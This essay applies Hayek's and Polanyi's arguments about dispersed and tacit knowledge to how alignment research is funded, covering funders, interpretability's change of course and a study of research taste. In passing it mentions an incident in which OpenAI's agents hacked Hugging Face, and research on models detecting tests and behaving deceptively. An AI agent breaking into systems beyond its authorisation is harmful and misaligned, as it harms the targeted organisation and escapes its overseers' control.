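# The knowledge problem in alignment research: Hayek, Polanyi and the case against central steering

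## The question of who chooses alignment researchers' problems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, describes the task in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. One researcher might try to work out a model's goals from its internal workings, while another tries to prove theorems about how learning systems behave in situations they never met in training. Money and skilled people are limited, so either the researchers or their funders have to choose which problems get worked on.

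One argument, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that funders should mostly let alignment researchers choose their own problems, because no funder can collect the researchers' judgments about which problems they can make progress on.

People in the field disagree about what counts as alignment research. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong, named only a handful of groups that work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Most of the AI safety community, they wrote, works instead on evaluating what models can do, assessing risks, policy, and "control" (keeping a possibly misaligned system from doing damage). One commenter, who also counted research on today's models, guessed at "a few hundred people". The wider definition suits a question about funding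 better, since funders pay for the whole range. But a funder who adopts the narrow one will back quite different problems, so the choice of definition partly determines which problems get funded.

### Who pays

Funding for alignment research comes from philanthropic foundations, government grants and the internal budgets of AI companies, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), and these funders share no common standard for what to support. Inside a company, a manager chooses what to fund, and outsiders see little of how. Outsiders also can't see how many people are involved. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) could only estimate roughly that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

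The categories overlap. AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, has £27 million to give, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. Anthropic and Microsoft are partners too.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (roughly, bringing people and organisations into the field). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. These totals cover more than alignment research, for which the post gives no separate figure.

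Other funders are growing as well. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of best guesses from the summer of 2026, expects $350 million that year from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Its estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that, so its judgment has a large influence on the field. By the bulletin's count, it has about 70 staff working on AI safety, or roughly $14 million in giving per staff member, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint.

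More money for alignment research is probably coming. Anthropic has listed its shares, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nobody knows what share will go to alignment. Even a small share would make it matter more who chooses the problems, because a funder with ten times the money can draw ten times as many people to the problems it prefers.

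### What it means to steer

A funder is any person or body that decides to put money into research, such as a foundation, a ministry or the head of a company's safety team. Central steering, or steering for short, means that a funder or other authority, rather than the researchers who would do the work, decides which research problems get effort. Delegation means leaving that decision to the person who knows the circumstances.

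No funder can avoid choosing altogether. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications in its first round and paid for 60. Still, the applicants had written those proposals, so most of the choice of problem began with them. (Perhaps less of it than appears. AISI assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility and innovation, among other things, and its staff then worked with 101 shortlisted applicants on their "theory of change", the account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Applicants who know what a funder looks for presumably write with that in mind.)

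Coefficient Giving practises active grantmaking, in which the funder spots a gap and looks for people to fill it. It usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Coefficient Giving writes that when its staff think an organisation should exist but doesn't, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it". Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to take up "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

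Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is harder to classify. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that is to scale up "rigorous alignment research". The funder chose the leader and, broadly, the style of work, but Irving and the staff presumably make the enormous number of choices about which theorem or experiment comes next. Like most real cases, the grant combines some steering with a lot of delegation, and the argument for leaving researchers alone applies more strongly to some parts of it than to others.

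The knowledge problem most affects judgments of tractability, which is how much progress one can expect from a given amount of work on a problem. Tractability is separate from importance. A funder may be right that undetected deception by AI systems would be a catastrophe and still have no idea whether spending another $5 million on detecting it would produce any progress. Tractability also depends on who works on the problem and when. A problem can be hopeless for a theorist with no computing budget and fairly easy for a group that finished building the right tools last week.

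### The argument in five premises

1. Researchers hold the knowledge of which problems are tractable, for whom and when, and each of them holds a different piece of it.
2. Much of that knowledge cannot reach a funder in usable form, or cannot reach one in time.
3. Decisions that rest on it go better when the people who hold it make them.
4. Researchers left free fit their choices together without a centre.
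5. What funders know in addition does not outweigh what steering loses.

The conclusion is that funders should steer little.

The first three adapt Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reads that essay as a claim about what any single mind can know, not only as a complaint that planners are inefficient. The fourth comes from a 1962 essay by Polanyi that described science as a self-governing republic. The fifth is a comparison, and only facts about alignment research and its funders can settle it.

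Suppose that in January a foundation funds work on lie detectors for language models. By March, one of the groups it funds has found that its detector fails on the newest model, for reasons that look fundamental. A student in the group has also noticed something odd in a neighbouring problem, which looks like two weeks' work and might be important. The group knows that it should switch. The foundation's programme officer could learn this too, but only if somebody wrote it up, the officer could tell a good hunch from an excuse, and all this happened before the student moved on to something else. A central funder would face the same difficulty with a few hundred researchers, whose prospects shift like this every month.

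The second premise matters more than it may seem to. The argument works only if some of the scattered knowledge resists collection, either because it goes stale or because the people who have it can't put it into words. If researchers could convey all of it in a questionnaire, a funder who did the administrative work of collecting it could steer well.

The case against central steering also depends on researchers coordinating themselves, because sensible individual choices can add up badly. Fifty people might each pick the most tractable problem in sight and find that they have all picked the same one. A programme officer who receives fifty near-identical proposals can see the duplication, while none of the applicants can. So one can accept that researchers know best about their own next step and still favour a fair amount of steering, on the ground that researchers coordinate poorly or that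 the funder's overview is worth a lot. The most serious disagreement is probably over these two claims, since few people on either side would deny that researchers know things their funders don't.

The word "little" in the conclusion is vague, and the premises do not make it more precise. They support putting the burden of proof on the funder who wants to direct research, and that support gets stronger as the decision gets more detailed.

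### Two other arguments against steering

A common objection to funders choosing research problems concerns incentives rather than knowledge. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points to Redwood Research, a safety lab that Coefficient Giving supports. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, yet the next wave of money for such groups depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of two of the field's main donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, depends on AI. A funder who gets richer as AI companies do might be slow to pay for research whose findings would hurt those companies.

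Funders' bad incentives may well be a serious problem, but they are separate from the problem of what funders can know. A well-meaning funder with no financial stake would still not know in January what a research group will find in March. The remedies also differ. Independent donors and conflict-of-interest rules can address bad incentives, but they don't help a programme officer predict which experiment is about to work.

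In practice, people use the arguments about incentives and knowledge together. In the comments on Wentworth (2023), *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, whose account of scarce money is now out of date, one commenter raised the idea of public funding. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that no funding at all would be better, because of the incentives and selection pressures that government money brings. When pressed, Wentworth turned to the problem of knowledge, arguing that the politician at the top would understand almost nothing of the field and would have to defer to whoever passed for an expert. A selfless politician would have this problem just as much.

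The knowledge argument also assumes that researchers, left alone, will use what they know to get alignment solved, and this assumption is easier to challenge. Wentworth doubts it too. In a comment on Herd (2026), in *Almost nobody is funded to figure out what work would solve...*, Wentworth complained that people run into the hard parts of alignment and then "slide off" to something that feels easier. If this is common, researchers may use their knowledge of which problems are tractable to choose those problems over the ones that matter. The third premise would then need substantial qualification.

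The other neighbouring argument is that researchers have a right to choose their own problems, and that a funder who directs them violates it. A demonstration that steering produces safer AI for the same money should change the mind of someone who holds the knowledge argument, but not of someone who holds the freedom argument. Polanyi's 1962 essay argues, at least in large part, from results. Pielke (2026), in *The New Republic of Science*, summarises it as defending self-governing science by its benefits to the public. The appeal to a right is also rather weak against a private donor such as Dustin Moskovitz, since a right to choose one's problems hardly includes a right to his funding.

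### Where the argument appears

Alignment researchers and their funders have made most of these points, usually one at a time and often in comment threads. Nobody seems to have combined them into a full argument about alignment funding.

*Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to addressing this question, though it is about funding for effective altruist projects in general. It compares grantmakers to the Soviet officials who struggled to set the right price for every good. Both have imperfect information, so grantmakers rely on proxies, such as whether a contact can vouch for the applicant or whether the applicant's theory of how to do good matches their own. The post recommends a greater variety of grantmakers and supports this with an analogy to virus scanners. Two scanners that each miss 10% of viruses will together miss only 1%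 if their misses are independent, but they are no better than one if they miss the same viruses.

This is a good argument for having many funders, but it doesn't show that any of them should steer less. Ten foundations with ten different blind spots could each dictate problems in detail. The post also leaves out self-coordination. Its critics replied that a harmful project needs only one of many independent funders to approve it, and that grantmakers do valuable work building new fields. One commenter said they had never before heard anyone compare effective altruist funding to the USSR, which suggests the idea had not circulated much.

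Herd quotes a donor who might pay for more alignment work "if I could tell what would be useful", and proposes paying people to find out. One researcher answered that the clearest signal comes from trying an idea and seeing where it fails. If that is right, some of the knowledge a funder wants does not exist until somebody has started the work. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post from November 2025, suggests that problems that leaders and policymakers find hard to grasp tend to be neglected because funders also find them hard to grasp. But the same sentence includes researchers among those who miss these problems, which complicates any case based on what researchers know.

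Some funders act on a version of the argument without stating it. Manifund gives individuals budgets to grant as they see fit, and in *Manifund 2025 Regrants* it asks them for grants that are "local, small & fast", made within their own networks. A small donor commenting on *Alignment Fellowship* describes spending $12,000 on about a year of training for a mathematics PhD, who went on to discover "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models misbehave. The donor rates well-judged grants of this kind far above those of the large funders. This is a single success reported by the person who funded it, and we don't know how many similar grants failed.

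Most writing that connects Hayek to AI is about something other than research funding. A newcomer to LessWrong asked in the forum's winter 2024–25 open thread whether anyone had engaged deeply with Hayek's 1945 essay in relation to alignment, but had AI governance in mind. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou asks whether AI would let a planner run an economy after all, and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* applies Hayek's reasoning to ethics.

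## Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is about economies rather than laboratories. Economists had argued for twenty-five years over whether a central board could run an economy. The essay begins with the easy case for such a board, in which a single mind has all the relevant information, including what people want and what means exist to provide it. The remaining problem is one of logic, and economists had already shown that the solution is to shift resources between uses until no further shift would help.

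A research funder's version (the translation isn't Hayek's) would go as follows. Let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the progress toward safe AI that xᵢ dollars would bring on problem i. With a fixed budget and diminishing returns, the best division of the money is the one at which the last dollar brings equal progress on every problem that gets any:

f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = … = fₙ′(xₙ)

If the last dollar did more good on problem 1 than on problem 2, moving a dollar from problem 2 to problem 1 would be a gain. Dividing the money would be a routine calculation for someone who had the curves relating spending on each problem to the good it does, but nobody has them. The slope of each curve is roughly what people mean by tractability, weighted by how much the problem matters.

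Hayek complained that economists called such data "given" without asking to whom. The knowledge "never exists in concentrated or integrated form", but as incomplete and often contradictory fragments held by separate people. For example, one research group may know that a method fails on large models, while another knows how to fix it. Nobody has both facts, which together would settle whether the method deserves more money.

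### Who does the planning

In the essay, Hayek counts any decision about how to use scarce resources as planning, and he does not object to planning as such. The dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many people should plan separately. Hayek judges the two arrangements by which makes fuller use of what people already know. That depends on whether it is easier to get all the scattered knowledge to the centre or to give each person the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans in with everyone else's.

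Some writers have applied this argument to donors. Philanthropy Daily has argued that private grantmakers should heed Hayek on the limits of knowledge, and City Journal's *Good Riddance to Effective Altruism* calls that movement "a voluntary form of central planning". The comparison is only partly fair, because central planning, for Hayek, meant directing the whole economy by one plan, whereas a foundation directs only its own grants. Alignment research is closer to Hayek's case than most fields, since Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of the money. But a researcher it turns down can still apply to AISI or Longview, or look for a job at an AI company.

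Hayek also mentioned a halfway house, in which the state hands the planning to organised industries, and remarked that many people talk about it but few like it when they see it. A funder does something similar by giving one organisation a very large grant to cover a whole area. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, explains how this could go wrong, since only the managers' knowledge affects the decisions in any managed organisation. That claim is too strong for a laboratory whose director lets people follow their hunches. Still, a funder who gives $50 million to an organisation with a domineering director has only moved the central decision to that director.

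### The circumstances of time and place

Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", not scientific knowledge in the sense of general rules. His everyday examples include knowing of a machine that stands partly idle, or of a surplus that could tide a firm over an interruption in supply. Another is the shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. In a research group, the equivalent might be knowing that a block of computing time is unbooked, or that a postdoc who knows the code thoroughly is leaving in June.

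Hayek argues that nearly everybody has useful knowledge that others lack. Other people benefit from a person's knowledge only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to him or are made with his active coöperation". The second option leaves room for a funder who talks to researchers all the time and makes decisions with them.

Hayek thought this knowledge mattered because things change. He argued that central planning would be much easier if planners could set a detailed plan and follow it for years. His argument is therefore strongest where the relevant facts change fastest. It applies well to alignment research, because AI companies replace the models that researchers study within months.

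Hayek next argues that a central authority can't take in every circumstance, so it works from statistical totals. Compiling these totals means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Dourado gives an example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a summary of the essay. If one household wants more eggs and its neighbour wants fewer by the same number, the neighbourhood's total demand for eggs hasn't changed, but the eggs should now go to different people.

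### What the label "interpretability" hides

Funders also have totals, such as the dollars going to one research area or the number of groups working in another. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied how effective altruists categorise, rank and measure causes, with AI safety as one of three cases, and found "various and contested ambitions to direct knowledge production".

One popular category is interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models from their internal workings. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's team changed course within about a year. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models, but it now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the real goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda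 (2025), draws on work at Anthropic on whether a model detects that it is being tested. In that work, a simple method of pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction worked better than more complex ones.

A foundation might budget $30 million for interpretability. If every group it funds changed course in the same way, the total would still be $30 million. The budget could cover both a complete account of how a small model works and a quick test of whether a crude detector catches a large model lying. Nanda's team would presumably prefer the test, and someone who still believes in reverse-engineering would prefer the complete account. Even two groups proposing the same detector can differ in ways that determine which one to fund. One may have access to a recent model's internals, or may know that a cruder baseline already does as well. So a funder can hardly tell from the total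 whether the field has enough interpretability research.

Finer categories help somewhat. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call for proposals and put seven of them under "Model transparency", from monitoring a model's activations to designing more transparent architectures. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, titled a call *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* but requested something narrower, new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour. Both funders evidently know that the label is too coarse.

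Funders also read proposals, which contain much that category totals leave out. DeepMind's team published its change of course, though after some delay. *Neel Nanda*, his profile at the training programme MATS, dates the growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to the middle of 2024, and the team's posts on its pivot appeared around the start of December 2025. A well-connected programme officer would have heard much sooner. Hayek's point about statistics therefore counts against a funder who steers by category totals, but much less against one who steers by reading and talking to people, although this takes staff time, which Coefficient Giving says it lacks.

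### The concession about experts

Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge, "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command the best knowledge available. This concession matters more for research than for shipping. A funder could take it as permission to assemble the best alignment researchers and let them choose which problems everyone works on.

Hayek added that this merely shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. That may be manageable in a settled science, where most people agree on who is good, but in alignment research the choice of experts can decide which work gets funded. A panel committed to reverse-engineering would fund different work from a panel of Nanda's colleagues, and a funder choosing between the panels needs the judgment that the panel was supposed to provide.

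Hayek also thought that scientific knowledge was only a small part of what a planner would need. For research it is surely a larger part. A panel can tell whether a proof technique is sound, or whether somebody tried the same idea six years ago and failed. It is less able to tell whether a particular group could carry the idea out by spring. The 1945 essay does not establish how much of the knowledge needed to judge tractability is general and how much is local. If nine-tenths of it is general, a good panel will usually choose better than the researchers would, and the first premise of the case against steering is mostly false.

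Fifteen years later, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) trusted expert panels less, arguing that the case against letting a "senate" of the most reputed scientists direct all research was nearly as strong as the case against direction by outsiders. He thought the decisive steps in science usually come when an individual exploits an accidental combination of knowledge, gifts and contacts. He wanted as many independent centres of work as possible and, where research is expensive, many independent sources of money, so that an unorthodox thinker might find someone sympathetic. He even doubted whether very large foundations have always done good, since they depend on majority opinion and so tend to exaggerate swings in scientific fashion.

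This helps opponents of steering, but less than it seems to. The senate would direct all research under one plan, unlike an expert panel that spends one foundation's budget. Hayek reserved free choice of problems mainly for people who had already proved themselves, which would leave out many newcomers to alignment. The evidence is also thin, consisting largely of a 1958 book by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, which traced more of the main technological advances to individuals than people generally believed.

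Hayek also concedes in the same pages that giving a goal priority in a central allocation will get people there sooner if the goal is "already known to be achievable". In alignment, running an established test on every new model is such a goal, and a funder who wants it done can pay for it. Hayek's case for leaving researchers free is much stronger when the goal is a method for aligning systems far more capable than people, because nobody knows whether such a method is achievable or what it would look like.

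### Tin, and what research has in place of prices

Hayek himself says that leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" solves only part of the problem. To decide well, a person who knows their own surroundings intimately also needs to know enough about the wider system to fit their decision into it.

In an economy, prices carry the information people need to adjust to distant changes. Suppose that a new use for tin turns up somewhere in the world, or that a source of supply fails. Either way, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin start to economise on it. Some turn to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and then to substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, and hardly any of them know what happened. Nobody has to survey the whole market, because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap" for the information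 to spread.

Prices convey only part of what people need to know. Liberty Fund (2017) warns that later economic models treated prices as sufficient statistics, or summaries of everything a person needs to know, and that the knowledge Hayek was talking about got lost in the process. A price is useful to people who already know a lot about their own situation. So a substitute for prices in research wouldn't have to be perfect either, but it would have to move people in roughly the right direction.

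Research has prices for what it uses, such as computing time and salaries, but not for what it produces. If progress on lie detection were sold in a market, each researcher who joined a crowded method would push the price down, and after fifty had joined, the next would go elsewhere without needing to know that the others existed. Walstad (2002), in *Science As a Market Process*, still sees many similarities between science and an ordinary market. McQuade and Butos (2003), in *Order-Dependent Knowledge and the Economics of Science*, think the analogy is misleading. They consider science a spontaneous order, meaning one that arises without a designer, but not a market, because scientists publish and cite one another and never exchange property. They seem clearly right on the narrow matter of prices.

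Citations are the most obvious substitute for prices. A citation shows that somebody found a piece of work worth mentioning, but McQuade and Butos consider it a far less sensitive indicator of value than a money price. Scientists cite work because they used it, are reviewing the area, or think it is wrong, and a simple count adds all these together. Well-known authors also get somewhat more citations for comparable work. In *The Tactics of Secondhandism*, Yeager objects to calling such counts a market test. When buyers pay enough for a good to cover its costs, this implies that producing it hasn't diverted resources from something consumers wanted more. A citation doesn't imply this, because the person citing a paper gives up almost nothing.

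The worst defect of citations as a guide to choosing problems is that they don't fall when a topic gets crowded. If each paper on a topic cites ten earlier ones on it, the average paper will collect about ten citations whether the topic has fifty authors or five hundred. While the topic is growing, early papers collect more than that, so citations can draw researchers toward crowded topics. Citations also arrive late, and they don't cover work that a company's alignment team never publishes. History News Network's *Market Prices and Peer review* (2007) proposes peer review as science's counterpart to prices, but peer review also comes late, at least for journal papers, because reviewers judge work that is already done.

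Hiring looks more promising, since salaries are real prices. If three organisations are competing for people who can do a certain kind of theory, a student can learn something from that. But the student learns only which skills employers want, and a vacancy for an "interpretability researcher" leaves out as much as the funder's category does. When much of the money comes from one foundation, vacancies at the groups it supports also partly reflect that foundation's opinion. AI companies may be hiring for reasons that have more to do with their products.

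The size of a grant conveys less still, because it mostly follows the cost of the work. A project that trains large models needs a million dollars, while a better idea may need only one salary. Schmidt Sciences set its range, $300,000 to $1 million, before anyone had applied. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) is closer to a price list. It marks the funder's favourite topics with a star, marks others with a dagger to warn of a high bar, and advises applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers. These marks give the person on the spot some information about the wider system. But they record one funder's opinion at one date, whereas a price would combine the decisions of everyone involved and change as they learned more. Hayek noted that even real prices work less well as they become more rigid.

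One possible way to create the missing price is a market in the good that altruistic projects do. *Ben Snodin's Shortform* describes such a scheme, called certificates of impact, with which Paul Christiano and Katja Grace once ran an experiment. In alignment, the main buyers would probably be today's large funders, so they would heavily influence a price that was meant to improve on their judgment.

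Without prices, the case for free choice depends on researchers having some other way to learn what the rest of the field is doing. Polanyi proposed mutual adjustment, in which scientists respond to one another's results. A funder could also publish a map of the field.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The 1945 essay is about knowledge that somebody already has. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek went further and described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused. It would be absurd to hold a race, an examination or a scientific contest if everyone knew in advance who would win. Competition has considerable drawbacks, including the failure of many people's plans, and is worthwhile only because its results are unpredictable. It even has to discover which things count as goods.

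A funder who interviewed every alignment researcher and got complete, honest answers would still not learn which approach works, because none of them know. If they find out, it will be by trying. Hayek adds in the lecture that people's skills consist largely in an ability to notice opportunities, and that they couldn't explain this ability to a government agency. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

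A funder can accept all of this and still steer research. Because discovery requires rival attempts, a foundation could choose ten different approaches and fund them all. Hayek would presumably answer that the foundation is guessing which approaches to include, before researchers have discovered others. That seems right, but if researchers left alone all follow the same fashion, they might produce only three approaches, and the foundation's list would then be more varied.

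Competition also requires some way to find out who has lost. A firm that makes things nobody wants runs out of money. An alignment method can succeed on today's models and still fail on much more capable ones, and nobody can be sure whether it will until those models exist. Proxy tasks like those Nanda recommends are meant to supply the missing test, but they are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real problem. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) raises a different doubt, that competition in innovation is ambiguous because nobody can predict its consequences. In alignment, for instance, a free search might turn up a technique that mostly helps people build more dangerous systems.

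Hayek distinguished economic competition from science. Competition uncovers temporary circumstances, while science looks for general facts, which have "ample time to demonstrate their value". A general fact about neural networks will still be true next year, so a research funder who acts slowly loses less than a shipper who does. But who should try what next depends on circumstances as temporary as those in shipping, and people who expect very capable AI soon don't think the field has ample time.

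Hayek also admits in the lecture that nobody can check how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because the checker would already need to know the facts. One can only compare results in places that use competition with results in places that don't. He insisted on judging markets against real alternatives, never against an ideal. The same rule has to apply to both sides in research funding, so the comparison is between actual programme officers and actual researchers, with the fashions and blind spots of each.

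### How far the first three premises follow

The first premise is that researchers hold the knowledge of what is tractable, and that each holds a different piece. Hayek gives a reason to expect this but little evidence about research. His examples are mostly commercial, and his concession about experts excludes from the argument whatever part of tractability is general scientific knowledge.

The second premise, that much of this knowledge can't reach a funder in usable form or in time, is better supported. The point about statistics gives it limited support, because funders have other sources. The point about change supports it more, and the 1968 lecture supports it most, because no reporting system can collect what nobody has found out yet.

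The third premise, that decisions go better when the people who hold the knowledge make them, needs two more assumptions. The researcher must know something about the wider field, and research has no prices to convey that information. The researcher must also want what the funder wants, and Wentworth's complaint about people who drift away from the hard parts of alignment has already cast doubt on this. Hayek claimed two advantages for the market: it can use the knowledge of all its participants, and it serves all their different aims. He admitted in the lecture that it does not ensure that more important ends come before less important ones. A donor whose single aim is safe AI would gain from the wider use of knowledge but not from the variety of aims.

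Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, examines the general argument that science needs freedom to organise its collective effort efficiently, and concludes that the argument rests on critical preconditions and has to be weighed afresh in each case. For alignment, the precondition most in doubt is the one that Hayek conceded. Someone who wants funders to leave researchers alone has to show that a well-chosen panel of colleagues would lack much of what the researchers know about tractability.

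## What researchers know and cannot easily tell a funder

A panel of well-chosen colleagues may lack some of what a researcher knows, and what a funder can do about it depends on the reason. Perhaps nobody asked, in which case a phone call is enough. Perhaps the researcher could write it all down, but doing so would take weeks away from other work. Or perhaps the researcher uses the knowledge without being able to put it fully into words. Only this last kind is tacit knowledge in Michael Polanyi's strict sense, and a phone call would do very little to convey it.

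People easily confuse these cases. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay against using AI to run economies, illustrates Hayek's knowledge of time and place with a farmer who knows that a field drains badly in its southeast corner. It adds that people with such knowledge often struggle to explain how they acquired it. That may be true, but a planner doesn't need to know how the farmer found out. The farmer can state the fact in one sentence, and so can the owner of Hayek's half-idle machine. In most of Hayek's 1945 examples, the person with the knowledge could state it if somebody asked in time.

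Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His main example is recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd of a thousand but can't say how. Polanyi noted that the police can get a description from a witness by offering a large stock of noses and mouths to choose from, but the witness still has to recognise the right nose and can't explain how they do that either. In Polanyi's account, people rely on many small clues while attending only to the whole they form.

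Polanyi thought that scientists recognise good problems tacitly. In Plato's *Meno*, searching for something seems either unnecessary, because you already know what it is, or futile, because you wouldn't recognise it if you found it. Polanyi answered that a scientist can sense something hidden, and sense getting closer to it, before being able to say what it is. If that is right, judgments of tractability are essentially tacit, since a researcher who could explain exactly why a problem can be solved would already have solved much of it. This seems too strong for a lot of alignment research, where people also judge tractability from plain facts, such as whether the code exists.

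### Lasers that nobody could build from the papers

*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, provides the classic evidence that written instructions can leave out a skill. A TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced one in 1970, and other laboratories set out to copy it. Collins visited British laboratories that were trying and asked how they had learned what to do. None had succeeded from published articles alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had dealt personally with people who already had one. Talking to someone who knew the subject but had never built a working laser didn't help, and even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success.

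Laser builders sometimes passed on knowledge without realising it. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins describes an electrical lead that had to be short. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser got a short lead without thinking about it, while someone who arranged the parts differently could end up with a longer lead and a laser that failed. Once people understood why the length mattered, anybody could write it in the instructions. So knowledge can be tacit for a few years and then become explicit. In a 2001 paper on measurements of sapphire, Collins distinguished other reasons why people fail to pass on knowledge. Sometimes they conceal it, and sometimes neither side realises there is a question to ask.

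The finding about middlemen is awkward for funders, because a programme officer who has read everything about interpretability research but never done any is in much the same position as those middlemen. Some funders recruit programme directors from research partly for this reason. But Collins studied the skill of making a device that everyone knew was possible, and a laboratory could judge its success by whether the laser worked. Choosing a research problem is a different skill, and it is much harder to tell who has it.

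### A researcher who thinks the work is exhausted

Suppose an interpretability researcher has spent eight months on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that a person can try to name. By June, she has come to think this line of work is exhausted, but her next report to the foundation that funds her isn't due until October.

Some of her reasons are simple facts that nobody has asked her for. Friends in two other groups tried the most promising fix and gave up, and neither group published. The foundation's report form has a space for milestones met but none for work she would now drop. One extra question would bring this out if she felt safe answering it, but she may not, because the grant is for sparse autoencoders and an honest answer could end her funding. The foundation could remove that fear by letting grantees change topic and keep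 the money, which would already give them much of the choice over what to work on.

Many more of her reasons come from about 200 failed training runs. She could explain any one of them, but a full account that an outsider could follow would take three weeks to write, and a new model might make it obsolete before anyone at the foundation had read it. The foundation could pay for the writing, or it could send someone to the group's meetings, where they would pick up most of this as it happened. The doubts that led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change course were probably of this kind, since the team could explain many of them once it sat down to write.

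A researcher can open a new batch of features and tell within a minute that they won't hold up on closer inspection. If somebody asks why, she mentions a couple of signs, but she has seen the same signs in features that did hold up, and those never worried her. A colleague may feel that another method is close to a breakthrough because its odd results keep suggesting the same conclusion. Neither of them can explain to someone else what the feeling is based on.

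Researchers can still give a funder a verdict, such as "I would stop this", when their reasons are tacit. The funder can then make the decision but can't check the reasons, and so has to decide whether to trust the researcher. A funder who always follows the researcher's verdict has in effect delegated the decision.

And the verdict may be wrong. Eight months of failure could simply have made her tired of the subject.

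### How far experienced researchers agree

People in the field call this kind of judgment research taste, meaning skill at judging, before the results are in, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which first required measuring how far experienced people agree about them.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, served as judges. For each question, a group of four read the three proposals, scored each from 1 to 5, and reported whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then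 split into pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking one researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had talked separately. Coin tossing would give 50%. Agreement on proposals written for the same question was as follows.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
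|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before any filtering, experienced safety researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion. With so few cases, even the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck.

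The benchmark includes only these confident judgments, and only pairs of proposals that the researcher scored at least two points apart. It also mixes proposals written for different questions and caps how often any one proposal can appear, because a single proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate agreement among experienced researchers at 77% on the remaining 92 pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The filters selected for clear cases, so a funder shouldn't expect 77% agreement on an ordinary set of applications.

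The recorded discussions are better evidence of what researchers can tell each other. In 17% of disagreements one person had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. So about a third of the disagreements concerned things a person can explain in a few minutes, which suggests that research taste can be partly communicated. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and this is where one would expect to find tacit knowledge. A further 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is partly a disagreement about what the research is for.

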